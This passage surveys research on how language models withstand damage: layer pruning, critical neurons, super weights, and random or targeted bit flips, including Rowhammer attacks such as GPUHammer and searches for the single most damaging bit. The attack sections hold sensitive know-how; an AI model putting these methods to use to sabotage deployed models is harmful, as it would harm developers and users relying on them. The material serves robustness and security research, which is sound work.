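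Their evidence came from one model recalling facts. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) extended this evidence to single attention heads and ordinary text. In Pythia-1B and other models, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair when the researchers replaced their output, across a million tokens of mixed text. The repair was again incomplete, and it can continue only while the components that compensate are intact.

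### One prompt and one predicted word

A coarse score can also hide damage. In *Model Medicine*, Jeong (2026) tested Gemma-2-2B, a small 26-layer model from Google, on the prompt "The capital of France is". He disturbed the attention part and the MLP separately in each of five layers, by setting the part's output to zero, doubling it, or replacing it with its average. None of the 30 perturbations changed the most probable next word, and Jeong concluded that the model was robust and had no single point of failure.

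That word was "a", which is a reasonable way to continue the sentence but doesn't require knowing the capital. A score that records only the top word also misses any change too small to put another word first. The largest effect Jeong found came from zeroing the MLP in block 20, which raised the probability of "a" from 20.7% in the intact model to 24.7%.

The sample is also too small to support the conclusion. It covers only 10 of the model's 52 parts, and all 30 trials used the same prompt, so they provide almost no evidence about other prompts. Even if the 30 trials had been independent and random, zero failures would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 10%.

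Jeong next tested the version of Gemma that Google had trained to follow instructions. It completed the same prompt with "Paris", which it gave a probability of 20.2%. Eight of 24 perturbations changed that answer, usually to a formatting symbol. Jeong interpreted this as a sign that the extra training had made the model more fragile. But the two versions of Gemma gave different answers to the prompt, so the comparison can't show whether the model was more fragile or its answer was easier to change. In Llama-3.2-3B, disabling the MLP in the first layer left the model unable to produce coherent text, as expected from the results of Lad and colleagues.

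### Arithmetic, code and summaries

Checking a damaged model's top predictions on ordinary text can miss a loss of ability to calculate, because few words in such text depend on a calculation. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) removed single layers from 7- and 8-billion-weight versions of Qwen, Llama and Mistral, then asked the models to produce full answers to GSM8K (school mathematics word problems), solve Python programming tasks and summarise news articles.

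Removing some layers had little effect, including early ones in Qwen and some deep ones in Llama. Removing certain others sharply reduced performance in mathematics and programming, and the positions of these layers depended on the model and the task. Summarisation stayed largely stable unless the deletion damaged the model's basic ability to write.

Removing layers near the worst ones for Qwen and Llama left the writing mostly intact, so garbled text does not fully explain the drops in reasoning. Conversely, removing layer 24 from Mistral made it ramble after a valid answer without lowering its scores. In one mathematics problem, a damaged model correctly worked out that a farmer had 32 chickens laying 6 eggs a day each, then multiplied 32 by 6 and got 364 instead of 192.

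To isolate arithmetic, Shrestha and colleagues gave the models 200 questions such as "What is (7 + 5) - 6?" and checked only whether the correct digit was the most probable next token. Removing layers near the middle of Llama substantially lowered its accuracy. This is strong evidence that the layers contribute to the calculation itself, since the model wrote no chain of reasoning in which earlier mistakes could affect the answer. Lad and colleagues found middle layers dispensable for most next-token predictions in ordinary text, but such layers can still be essential for arithmetic.

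Deleting some layers caused basic syntax errors in code. Without layer 23, Qwen failed to match its brackets much more often, for instance closing a square bracket with a round one. Some of the difference between tasks may come from how strictly each is scored, since one wrong character can make a program fail, but a different word usually doesn't ruin a summary.

### Retraining after removing a quarter of the layers

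Developers who remove layers to make a model faster usually retrain it afterwards. Shrestha and colleagues removed about 25% of the layers from each model, mostly choosing the ones that changed their input least. They then tried two kinds of retraining, both using answers written by the intact model.

The first was specific to GSM8K and updated all the remaining weights. Llama scored 79.3% before pruning and 0.9% after it, and retraining raised its score to a peak of 51.5%. Qwen fell from 89.4% to 2.1% and recovered to 65.2%. Mistral started at 46.1% and recovered only to 11.3%, but only 43% of its training answers were correct, so poor data may explain part of the failure. Data quality explains less of the shortfall for Llama and Qwen, whose training answers were 86% and 94% correct.

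The second kind of retraining used general instructions. In one such run, Llama kept an average of 90% of its original score on seven multiple-choice tests, but only 63% on four tests that required written answers. It scored 60.1% on GSM8K in this run, compared with 51.5% after the retraining aimed at GSM8K, so the pruned model could recover more than the targeted retraining had restored.

The contrast between 90% and 63% arises partly because Shrestha and colleagues did not correct for guessing. On one of the seven tests, Llama's accuracy fell from about 34% to 26%, which counts as keeping 77% of its score even though guessing alone would give 25%. Subtracting the guessing rate from the scores on all seven tests reduces Llama's average retention from 90% to about 76%, the same as its retention on GSM8K. Even after this correction, the models lost more in programming than on the multiple-choice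 tests, and Qwen also lost more in mathematics. Its multiple-choice retention falls from 80% to about 64% after the correction, compared with 33% on GSM8K.

Smaller tests on Qwen confirm that retraining left specific abilities impaired. All the rows below use the general retraining.

| Test for Qwen | Intact | 25% of layers removed | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, correct digit most probable | 96% | 37% | 74% |
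| Arithmetic, answer written out | 80% | 22% | 59% |
| Supplying a missing closing bracket | 85% | 40% | 49.5% |

Written answers were less accurate at every stage, so errors accumulate during writing. But the first row shows a large loss without any writing. Shrestha and colleagues also had another language model classify 100 wrong GSM8K answers from the intact Qwen and 100 from the pruned and retrained one. Logic errors were about equally common, at 67 and 66, while answers that failed only because of a miscalculation increased from 14 to 23. These counts describe only the mix of errors, and the pruned model made far more errors overall.

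Retraining Qwen on ten times as much data raised its GSM8K score but lowered its scores on summarisation and one of the programming tests, so its average barely changed. Shrestha and colleagues also retrained a model that its developers had cut to half its depth and then trained on about 94 billion tokens. It still scored only 23.9% on GSM8K, though its developers had reported better results after several more rounds of specialised training. Recovery may therefore be possible with much more training, and Shrestha and colleagues do not claim otherwise.

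Summarisation was also less robust to layer removal than the single deletions suggested. After 25% pruning and general retraining, Qwen kept 86% of its summarisation score and Llama 75%, but Mistral kept only 7%. The choice of layers mattered as much as the number removed. Llama kept 98% of its summarisation score when the researchers removed the two layers that changed their input least. When they removed two from the end, it kept only 4%, though it kept 87% of its mathematics score.

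### Neighbouring and spread-out layers

Removing several consecutive layers can do much more damage than removing the same number spread apart. In *A Comparative analysis of Layer-wise Representational Capacity in AR and Diffusion LLMs*, Goel, Garrepalli and colleagues (2026) tested this on LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which refines a whole text over several passes instead of writing one token after another. They ranked its layers by how little each changed the direction of the activity passing through it, then skipped the most redundant ones without retraining the model. In one version of the test they skipped only non-adjacent layers, and in another they skipped consecutive ones.

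With eight layers skipped, a quarter of the total, the model kept the following shares of its original scores:

| Choice of eight layers | Mathematics (GSM8K) | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Most redundant, no neighbours | 94% | 60% |
| Evenly spaced | 71% | 30% |
| Random | 62% | 21% |
| Consecutive | 40% | 8% |

Skipping consecutive layers hurt the model more than skipping non-consecutive ones only when enough layers were skipped. With six skipped, the model kept 95% of its mathematics score when the layers were consecutive and 94% when they were not, but for programming it already kept less when they were consecutive (70%, against 83%). Skipping evenly spaced layers also hurt the model more than skipping spread-out layers chosen for their redundancy, so spacing alone was not enough.

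Goel and colleagues attribute the benefit of spacing out skipped layers to each remaining layer receiving something close to its usual input. Self-repair may be another reason. In the Chinchilla model, layer 20 compensated for layer 18, and deleting several consecutive layers could remove both a layer and the one that compensates for it. Goel and colleagues did not test this, and they compared consecutive with spread-out skipping only on LLaDA.

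Ordinary language models may tolerate skipped layers much less well than LLaDA. Goel and colleagues also skipped layers in a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, again never skipping two adjacent layers. It kept 82% of its GSM8K score with two of its 28 layers skipped, 42% with four and 6% with six. LLaDA's early layers changed their input very little, but Qwen had no comparable run of layers. Dream-7B, a diffusion model built by retraining Qwen, also had none, and its instruction-following version kept only 4% of its score with six layers skipped.

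## Disabling the few neurons and weights that matter most

Many language models can lose a whole layer and still predict most words as before, but switching off three well-chosen neurons can leave a 72-billion-weight model unable to write a sentence. Deleting neurons one at a time does not reveal such a group, because removing any one of the three has little effect.

### Ranking neurons by their sensitivity to noise

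Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for such neurons in two stages. They first ran each model on a 30-token passage from Wikipedia, then ran it 100 more times with random noise added to the numbers that represent the passage inside the model. They ranked each neuron $s$ by the average change in its activation $A_s$:

$$\text{Imp}(s) = \frac{1}{100}\sum_{i=1}^{100}\left|A_s^{\text{clean}} - A_{i,s}^{\text{noisy}}\right|$$

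In the second stage, they set the top neuron's output to zero, then the top two, then the top three, measuring perplexity each time. They stopped once perplexity had risen at least tenfold, which they counted as a collapse, and called the disabled neurons critical.

Of the 21 models tested, which had from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, 18 collapsed after losing 3 to 13 neurons. The other three collapsed after losing 23, 28 and 45. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia articles for those three and for three of the more fragile models.

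| Model | Critical neurons | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3,860,000 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 23 | 61.05 | 1,280 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28 | 9.36 | 807 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

A model that assigned equal probability to every token in its vocabulary would have a perplexity of a few hundred thousand at most. The damaged Gemma-7B had a far higher perplexity, so it was confidently wrong. Three models with 70 or 72 billion weights scored zero on all seven benchmarks after losing their critical neurons. The damaged Llama-3.3-70B produced a row of backslashes when asked for the capital of France.

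Qin and colleagues count more than 1.1 billion neurons in the 72-billion-weight Qwen model. They must be counting something finer than neurons in the usual sense. Each ordinary neuron in a model this size has thousands of incoming weights, so 72 billion weights are enough for fewer than 10 million of them. Three neurons out of several million is still a tiny share.

The choice of a tenfold threshold matters more. With a hundredfold threshold, the search found no critical set in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct within the top 1,000 neurons. A perplexity of 101 is serious damage, but far less than the damage to Gemma-7B. Size doesn't explain the resistance, because the Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 72 billion weights needed only four and three neurons. The counts are upper limits, since the search adds neurons in a fixed order and never checks whether a smaller set would do.

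### Collapse at the last neuron

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has three critical neurons. When asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with the first neuron disabled, 0.46 with the first two disabled, and 0.000005 with all three disabled. "Paris" was still the most probable token after two were disabled, but it fell to 30,698th after the third.

To check whether one neuron was responsible for the collapse, Qin and colleagues disabled every combination of the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The model's perplexity rose from 17.9 to at most 18.5 with one neuron off, 19.7 with two and 24.9 with three. With all four off, it was about 1.6 million. The toy network with three neurons behaved the same way, except that this model fails only at the fourth deletion. The researchers suggest that the remaining critical neurons partly compensate until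 none is left.

Most of the critical neurons were in the down projection, the final step of the MLP, in the first and last layers. The down projection multiplies a long list of intermediate activations by a weight matrix to produce the shorter list that the MLP adds to the residual stream. Disabling neurons in the MLP's earlier steps was a much less efficient way to harm the model, but the effect was not always as mild as Qin and colleagues describe. Switching off the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons in those earlier steps raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's perplexity from 13 to 498, above their own threshold for collapse.

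The damage depended heavily on how the neurons were ranked. Switching off as many as 1,000 neurons did only modest harm to the three largest models when the ranking used the size of the neurons' activations or how strongly small changes to them affected perplexity. The paper's own ranking selected the same neurons for any text of more than about 10 tokens, in several languages. Switching off the neurons found in one version of Llama or Qwen also made other versions from the same family fail, so extra training had not removed the weakness.

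### Super weights

Some models depend heavily on a single weight. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one weight in Llama-7B to zero, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%, close to guessing on most of them. When they instead kept that weight and removed the 7,000 largest others, some of which were larger, perplexity rose only to 6.08.

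They called such a weight a super weight. Every one they found was in a down projection, usually in an early layer. Let $X_{ik}$ be the $k$-th intermediate activation at token $i$, and $W_{jk}$ the weight that connects it to the $j$-th output. The output is a sum over thousands of products:

$$Y_{ij} = \sum_k X_{ik}W_{jk}$$

If an activation and the weight that multiplies it are both unusually large, their product far exceeds the other terms in the sum and makes $Y_{ij}$ enormous. Yu and colleagues called this value a super activation. The residual connections carry it through the later layers at the same size and in the same position, regardless of the prompt.

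This also makes super weights easy to find. A tester runs the model on one prompt and looks for a layer where both the input and the output of the down projection contain a spike. The positions of the two spikes give the weight's column and row. The tester removes that weight and repeats the search until the large activations are gone. Most of the models had three or fewer super weights, and Phi-3-mini had the highest number, six.

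Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact Llama-7B assigned "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Over 500 prompts, removing the weight roughly doubled the probability of "the" and made a comma about ten times more likely, while words that carry meaning became less likely.

The super activation explains only part of the damage. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the super activation, the model regained about 42% of the lost accuracy, and perplexity was still 721. The weight also affects every other token in the text, which probably accounts for some of the remaining damage.

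### Why later layers need the large activation

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced these activations through several Llama and Qwen models in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*. One or two MLPs or attention parts near the start add huge values to a few entries of the residual stream, at only a few tokens. Those in between add values hundreds of times smaller, so this spike stays almost unchanged. Near the end, one or a few parts cancel it by adding equally large values of the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, the spike begins in the second layer's MLP, the same MLP where Yu and colleagues had found that model's super weight.

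The spike matters because these models rescale the residual stream before each attention part and MLP reads it. If $h$ is a list of $d$ numbers, they compute

$$\sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad \lVert h\rVert = \sqrt{h_1^2 + h_2^2 + \dots + h_d^2}.$$

Rescaling turns the list (1000, 1, 1, −1) into about (2, 0.002, 0.002, −0.002). The largest value dominates, so the next part of the model receives nearly the same input whatever the text was. Sun and colleagues therefore compare these large values to built-in constants of the model, which many attention heads use as a fixed point to attend to. If someone sets the 1000 to zero, the rescaled list becomes about (0, 1.15, 1.15, −1.15). The later layers then lose the constant and receive other numbers almost 600 times larger than normal.

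This account fits an odd result from Qin and colleagues, who multiplied the activations of the seven critical neurons in Llama-3.3-70B by various factors. Halving them raised perplexity only from 5.54 to 6.09. Reversing their sign raised it to 25.8, and setting them to zero raised it to 3.85 million. In the four-number example, a halved or reversed spike still dominates the other entries. But cutting the activations to 30% of their original values raised perplexity to 2,194, which the example doesn't predict. The account would also explain why critical neurons lie at both ends of a model, where the spikes begin and end.

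Nobody has shown that all critical neurons work this way. Ranking neurons by activation size failed to find the critical ones, which is some evidence against the explanation, although averaging over the whole text could hide spikes that occur at only a few tokens. The collapse probably does not depend on using zero as the replacement value. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) describes similar "keystone neurons" and reports a complete collapse even with a nonzero replacement. Removing the same number of neurons with unusually large weights harmed the model but did not cause a complete collapse.

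The dependence may also be avoidable. Sun and colleagues suppressed the spikes by changing the model's design, without making it worse at predicting text. They did not test whether such models still have critical neurons.

### The 2026 replication

In July 2026, researchers at Amazon Web Services repeated the deletion of super weights in five models (Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag, *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*). They used published coordinates to locate the weights and set between one and six to zero in each model. They also measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions on which guessing earns about 25%.

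| Model | Weights zeroed | Perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |

Perplexity worsened drastically in all five models, but OLMo-7B still kept about 73% of its above-chance accuracy. Subramanian and colleagues point out that the accuracy test only requires a model to rank four answers, which it may manage even when it can no longer write. They also credit OLMo-7B's larger capacity, but Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B are about as large and fell to chance. A simpler possible explanation is that Subramanian's team zeroed only two of the four super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for OLMo-7B.

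The replicators had no coordinates for the super weights in five other models, so they zeroed the two largest weights they found in the down projections. Perplexity and accuracy hardly changed. They concluded that removing super weights does not damage all language models, but this test can't support that conclusion. The published method does not choose weights by size alone, and removing 7,000 large weights from Llama-7B had already proved almost harmless. Qin and colleagues also broke three of the five supposedly unaffected models by switching off 4 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, 4 in Llama-3.2-3B and 11 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The replication does show that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance.

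Their other check gave the original claim more support. In OLMo-1B, the same nine positions produced the largest spikes in all 1,000 text samples, so the positions depend on the model rather than the prompt.

### Why random damage misses them

A model can have such weak points and still be robust to random damage. Suppose a model collapses only if three particular neurons all fail, and a tester deletes a random fraction $p$ of its neurons. The chance of hitting all three is very nearly

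$$P = p^3.$$

Randomly deleting 1% of the neurons removes all three critical ones with a probability of one in a million, and deleting 10% does so with a probability of one in a thousand. For an even chance of removing all three, a tester would have to delete 79% of the neurons at once or run about 700,000 separate trials at 1%. The search by Qin and colleagues needed 100 noisy runs and no more than 45 deletions for any of the 21 models. Random deletion misses the critical neurons for the same reason that it missed the most important directions in image classifiers.

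The calculation leaves out any other harm the deletion does. A model that has lost a random 10% of its neurons may perform badly even with all three critical neurons intact, since losing a random 5% lowered accuracy in the grammar tests. The calculation also assumes that the model has only one critical set. If it has several, the risk is higher, and a search that stops at the first set won't find the others.

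Random testing can expose a super weight whose loss alone disables the model. Deleting a random 1% of the weights has a 1% chance of removing it, so 100 independent trials have a 63% chance of removing it at least once. To notice the failure, the tester has to look at individual runs as well as their average. Stray hardware faults affect far fewer weights and would seldom hit it, but an attacker who can flip chosen bits could target it.

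Random tests by Qin and colleagues suggest that rare, severe cases do occur. They switched off 1,000 random neurons in one step of Llama-3.2-1B's MLPs and repeated this 100 times. Perplexity averaged 113, with a standard deviation of 191. Since perplexity cannot fall below 1, a spread that wide means a minority of the trials did far more damage than the rest.

Even when damage is targeted, it usually takes much more than this to remove one particular skill. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) tested language models specialised for single tasks and removed the neurons most relevant to the task first. The models came close to failure when about 5% were gone and collapsed near 10%. Removing the least relevant neurons first lowered accuracy gradually, with no breakdown even at 35%.

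### AI agents that repair damaged networks

Repairing a network with several faults poses the same difficulty in reverse. *Bench the Weights* (Faro, Lopardo and colleagues, 27 November 2026) tested this on 42 public networks with up to 230 million weights, for language, images and other kinds of data. An AI agent planted two or three bugs in each network. The bugs altered at most 3% of the weights, for example by reordering neurons or reversing signs.

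A second AI agent then had 25 minutes to improve the network by reading and editing its weights. It could run the network 50 times but could not train it. Nobody told the agent that the network had been tampered with. It saw only the current score and a higher one, which the researchers presented as the score of another network with the same design. They measured recovery as the share of the lost performance that the agent won back:

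$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{repaired} - \text{damaged}}{\text{original} - \text{damaged}}$$

An agent that raised a classifier's score from 12% to 49%, when the original scored 71%, would have a recovery of 63%. The researchers counted a network as repaired if recovery was 75% or more. They tested 19 models, each twice on every network, and the table shows a selection.

| Model | Average recovery | Share of networks repaired |
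|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 80% | 73% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 49% | 35% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 38% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 33% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 28% | 29% |
| GLM-5.3 (Zhipu) | 11% | 0% |

GPT-6.2 Astra repaired 30 of the 42 networks in one round and 31 in the other. No model repaired 11 of them.

Thirteen of the 19 models usually found the bugs, editing a damaged part or correctly naming one in at least two thirds of their attempts. But agents often made a correct repair, saw no improvement and reversed it, because Faro and colleagues had chosen the bugs so that undoing one alone would recover less than 20% of the loss. Of the correct edits that agents abandoned, 85% had brought no gain. GPT-6.2 Astra kept about half of its correct edits that showed no gain, while most other models kept a quarter to a third. Judging each repair by the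 score alone fails here, just as deleting critical neurons one at a time does.

Some agents also used ablation to check whether a part contained a bug, by switching the part off or routing the signal around it. The four models with the highest recovery devoted at least 14% of their stated hypotheses to such tests or to comparing the network before and after an edit on the same inputs. GPT-6 Luna, a weaker model, used these methods as often but recovered only 10%.

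The 25-minute limit held many models back. On a subset of nine networks, Gemini 4 Neon's recovery rose from 25% to 83% when it had two hours and up to 1,000 runs, though it typically used only 93. The highest share of networks repaired also rose, from 29% for a model released in September 2026 to 73% for one released in November. These scores apply to small networks and to bugs that an agent can reverse exactly. Restoring a deleted super weight would be a different problem, because the network would no longer contain its original value.

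## Flipping single bits in a model's stored weights

A computer stores each weight as a row of bits, each either 0 or 1. A bit flip changes a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0, which changes the weight's value. Unlike layer removal, bit flips also happen by accident, for example when radiation disturbs a chip. Most flips have almost no effect, but a few can ruin a model with billions of weights.

### How a computer stores a weight

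The standard 32-bit format works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit $s$ gives the sign, eight bits give the exponent $e$, and 23 bits give the fraction $f$:

$$w = (-1)^s \times 2^{\,e-127} \times \left(1 + \frac{f}{2^{23}}\right)$$

For a weight of 0.5, the sign bit is 0, the exponent bits are 01111110 (126 in decimal) and the fraction bits are all 0, which gives $2^{-1}$. Flipping the top exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, so the weight becomes $2^{127}$, about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight by only $2^{-24}$, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, a range that includes nearly all weights in a typical network, so flipping it almost always makes the weight enormous or invalid.

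Developers usually store language models in formats with fewer bits to save memory. FP16 has five exponent bits and ten fraction bits, while BF16 keeps eight exponent bits and has only seven fraction bits. INT8 has no exponent and stores a whole number from −128 to 127, which the computer multiplies by a scale shared by a group of weights. The INT8 row below assumes that the largest weight in the group is 1, so the scale is 1/127 and 0.5 rounds to 64 steps.

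| Format | 0.5 after a flip in the top exponent bit (INT8: top bit) | Change from a flip in the last bit |
|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32 bits) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000006 |
| FP16 (16 bits) | 32,768 | 0.0005 |
| BF16 (16 bits) | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.004 |
| INT8 (8 bits) | −0.5 | 0.008 |

In formats with fewer bits, the smallest error a flip can cause is larger, but INT8 prevents extremely large errors. The worst flip in INT8 changes a weight by 128 quantization steps, roughly the size of the largest weight in the group.

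### Random faults in stored weights

Flipping even a small fraction of a model's bits can be catastrophic. In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model stored in INT8. Each bit in the model's main weight matrices had a 3 in 10,000 chance of flipping, or about 200,000 flips per trial. Perplexity stayed near its normal value of 25 in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them and reached 6,442 in the worst. Liu and Chen counted those 26 trials as catastrophic failures.

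They repeated the test 1,000 times on each of four other models at the same error rate. Qwen2.5-7B failed 34 times, Qwen2.5-0.5B twice, and Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B once each. Having 14 times as many weights as Qwen2.5-0.5B evidently didn't make Qwen2.5-7B more robust.

Liu and Chen then traced some of the failures to a single flip. In OPT-125M, flipping the top bit of one weight was enough to raise perplexity to about 2,480. That weight multiplied an activation that reached about 6, while the surrounding ones mostly stayed between −0.2 and 0.2. If a flip changes a weight by $\Delta w$ and the weight multiplies an activation $x$, the output changes by

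$$\Delta y = x\,\Delta w,$$

so the same flip did at least 30 times as much damage there as it would have done next to an ordinary activation. Super weights also act through unusually large activations. One flip raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity from 5 to 21,800, and another raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 6 to 428,000. In both cases the altered weight multiplied the largest activation in its layer.

As a model of accidents, this test is far too harsh, because stray radiation would not flip 200,000 bits at once. But its results give a rough idea of the risk from one stray flip. Suppose every failure of OPT-125M came from a single fatal bit, and the model has $k$ of them. The failure rate of 5.2% then gives

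$$1 - (1 - 0.0003)^k = 0.052,$$

or about 180 fatal bits among roughly 680 million. One random flip would hit one of them about once in four million tries. The true number of fatal bits may be lower, since some failures may have needed several flips together.

### Faults in the chip's computation

A chip can also miscalculate while the stored weights stay intact. Most neural networks run on graphics processing units (GPUs). In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated brief faults in one GPU, the Nvidia A100. They ran six language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights and flipped random bits in the numbers that the GPU's instructions were using.

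With one fault, 21.7% of runs crashed or produced a different output, and with eight faults 85.6% did. If each fault had an independent 21.7% chance of causing trouble, eight would do so in

$$1 - 0.783^8 = 85.9\%$$

of runs. The faults therefore seem to have acted almost independently, unlike the deletion of critical neurons, where the last one does nearly all the damage.

Many of these runs crashed, because GPU instructions also calculate memory addresses and a wrong address often stops the program. Runs that finish with a wrong output and no warning are more worrying. Engineers call this silent data corruption. Flipping the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number caused it in up to 24% of runs on the Llama 3.2 models, while flips in the low-order bits caused it in less than 0.5%. In one run, a flip turned a value of about 0.2 into $6.8 \times 10^{37}$. Chai and colleagues counted any changed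 token as corruption, so some of the outputs counted as wrong may have been good answers.

Single-bit flips also poorly imitate the effects of a permanently defective chip. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Nvidia, simulated a data-centre GPU down to its individual logic gates. They fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, as a manufacturing defect or wear might, and ran 63 small test programs. The simulations took more than three million simulator hours and produced about 600 million silently corrupted values.

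About half of the corrupted values (50.7%) had become zero, and 48.3% were ordinary numbers with some bits wrong. Only 1% were infinite or invalid, so software that checks for such values would miss nearly all the corruption. In every part of the chip, at most 40% of the values with wrong bits had only one wrong bit. Exponent bits were the least likely to be wrong, because the circuits that calculate them are simpler.

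Tests that flip one bit chosen uniformly at random therefore don't match this kind of fault, because they produce too many exponent errors and no zeroed values. Zero ablation may better imitate about half the cases. However, the test programs' output memory contained zeros beforehand, so a zero remained whenever a fault made the GPU skip a calculation. In other programs, an old value might remain instead. Tung and colleagues did not run a language model, so their results don't measure how much these faults would degrade one's performance.

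Silent corruption occurs in practice. Tung and colleagues cite figures from Meta and Google. Meta attributed 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions during Llama 3 training to silent corruption, and Google reported such an event every week or two while training Gemini.

### Searching for the most damaging bit

An attacker would choose which bits to flip. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) assumed an attacker with full access to a model's weights and searched seven language models for the single flip that would do the most harm. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1.7 to 14 billion weights. To make the change hard to notice, they required the altered weight to stay within the range of the other weights in its layer, which ruled out values like $10^{38}$.

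In BF16, one flip reduced all seven models to 0% on MMLU, a four-option knowledge test on which they had scored 53 to 77%, and to 0% on a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative. Guessing would earn 25% on the first test and 50% on the second, so the damaged models had presumably stopped giving answers in the required form. These scores come from 100 questions per test and the best of three searches, so they are reasonable estimates of what an attacker could achieve, but not of the effect of a typical flip.

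INT8 was slightly harder to attack. When Guo and colleagues altered only the INT8 weights, one flip brought accuracy below the guessing rate in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test, and the other three took three to seven flips. But an INT8 model usually keeps some of its smaller sets of numbers in a 16-bit format, and when the search could also include those, one flip was enough in all 14.

In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) found much less consistent damage. They applied five published search methods to three language models, took the 64 highest-ranked bits from each search, and flipped each bit on its own. Without running a new search, they then flipped bits at the same positions in nine vision-language models, which answer questions about images and were built from those three language models. The table shows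 how many of the 64 flips cut accuracy by at least half, for the two search methods that did the most damage.

| Original model | Method A: language model | Method A: vision-language models | Method B: language model | Method B: vision-language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 64 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 62–63 | 44 | 33–46 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5–6 |

Method A found devastating bits in Mistral but none in Gemma, where method B found a few. So a model may have such bits even if one search finds none.

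The jump from 1 to 64 in the Llama row comes at least partly from the scoring. Llama-2-7B started at 47.1% on four-option questions, so a model guessing at random would lose only 47% of its score and miss the cut-off. The questions about images were open-ended, so guessing earned almost nothing. Perplexity rose above 1,000 after 61 of the 64 flips, which shows that the language model was badly damaged too.

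The vision-language results still matter for security because many developers build on the same few public models. An attacker could search a public language model for vulnerable bits and then damage a product built from it without seeing the product's weights.

A flip can also do damage that accuracy alone doesn't show. With method B, at least 14 of the 64 flips in Llama-2-7B made the model give the same answer to more than half of the questions, while its accuracy fell by less than 10%.

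Guo's and Wang's teams both simulated the flips in software, where they could change any bit. Fei (2026) points out in *ROBBIN* that on a real memory chip an attacker can flip only certain bits, which differ from chip to chip, and that trying to flip one often flips others nearby. Attacks planned without regard to the chip are therefore unreliable. Fei planned the attack around the flips that each of three memory chips actually produced, and it worked on all three, though only against small image classifiers.

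### GPUHammer and real graphics memory

*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first Rowhammer attack to flip bits in the memory of a separate GPU, an Nvidia RTX A6000 workstation card. Rowhammer is a long-known weakness of computer memory in which very frequent access to one row of cells disturbs the electrical charge in neighbouring rows. Earlier Rowhammer attacks had targeted the main memory of ordinary processors.

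The researchers found eight bits they could flip in the parts of memory they tested. They tried four of these on five image classifiers stored in FP16. Two of the flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight, and either one reduced average accuracy from 71.3% to about 0.1%, the accuracy of guessing among 1,000 classes. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one and to 0.02% with the other. The remaining two flips hit fraction bits and barely changed the results. ResNet50 still scored 80.24%.

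Each of these figures is the worst result from 50 attempts, each flipping a bit in a different, randomly chosen weight. Eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of accuracy on average. The bit's position within the weight therefore mattered far more than the choice of weight, and an attacker who can flip top exponent bits may hardly need to search for a vulnerable weight.

The attack worked only if the attacker shared the GPU with the victim, as customers of some cloud services do, and error correction was off. Lin and colleagues found no flips on two other Nvidia GPUs, the A100 and the RTX 3080. On the A6000, they could flip about 16 bits per gigabyte of memory, or roughly one in 500 million, so any particular bit of a model was very unlikely to be among them.

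A later paper, *GPUBreach* (2026), describes how an attacker can use bit flips to gain control of the whole computer, again with error correction off. Someone with that much control has easier ways to sabotage a model than flipping a bit in its weights.

### Error correction

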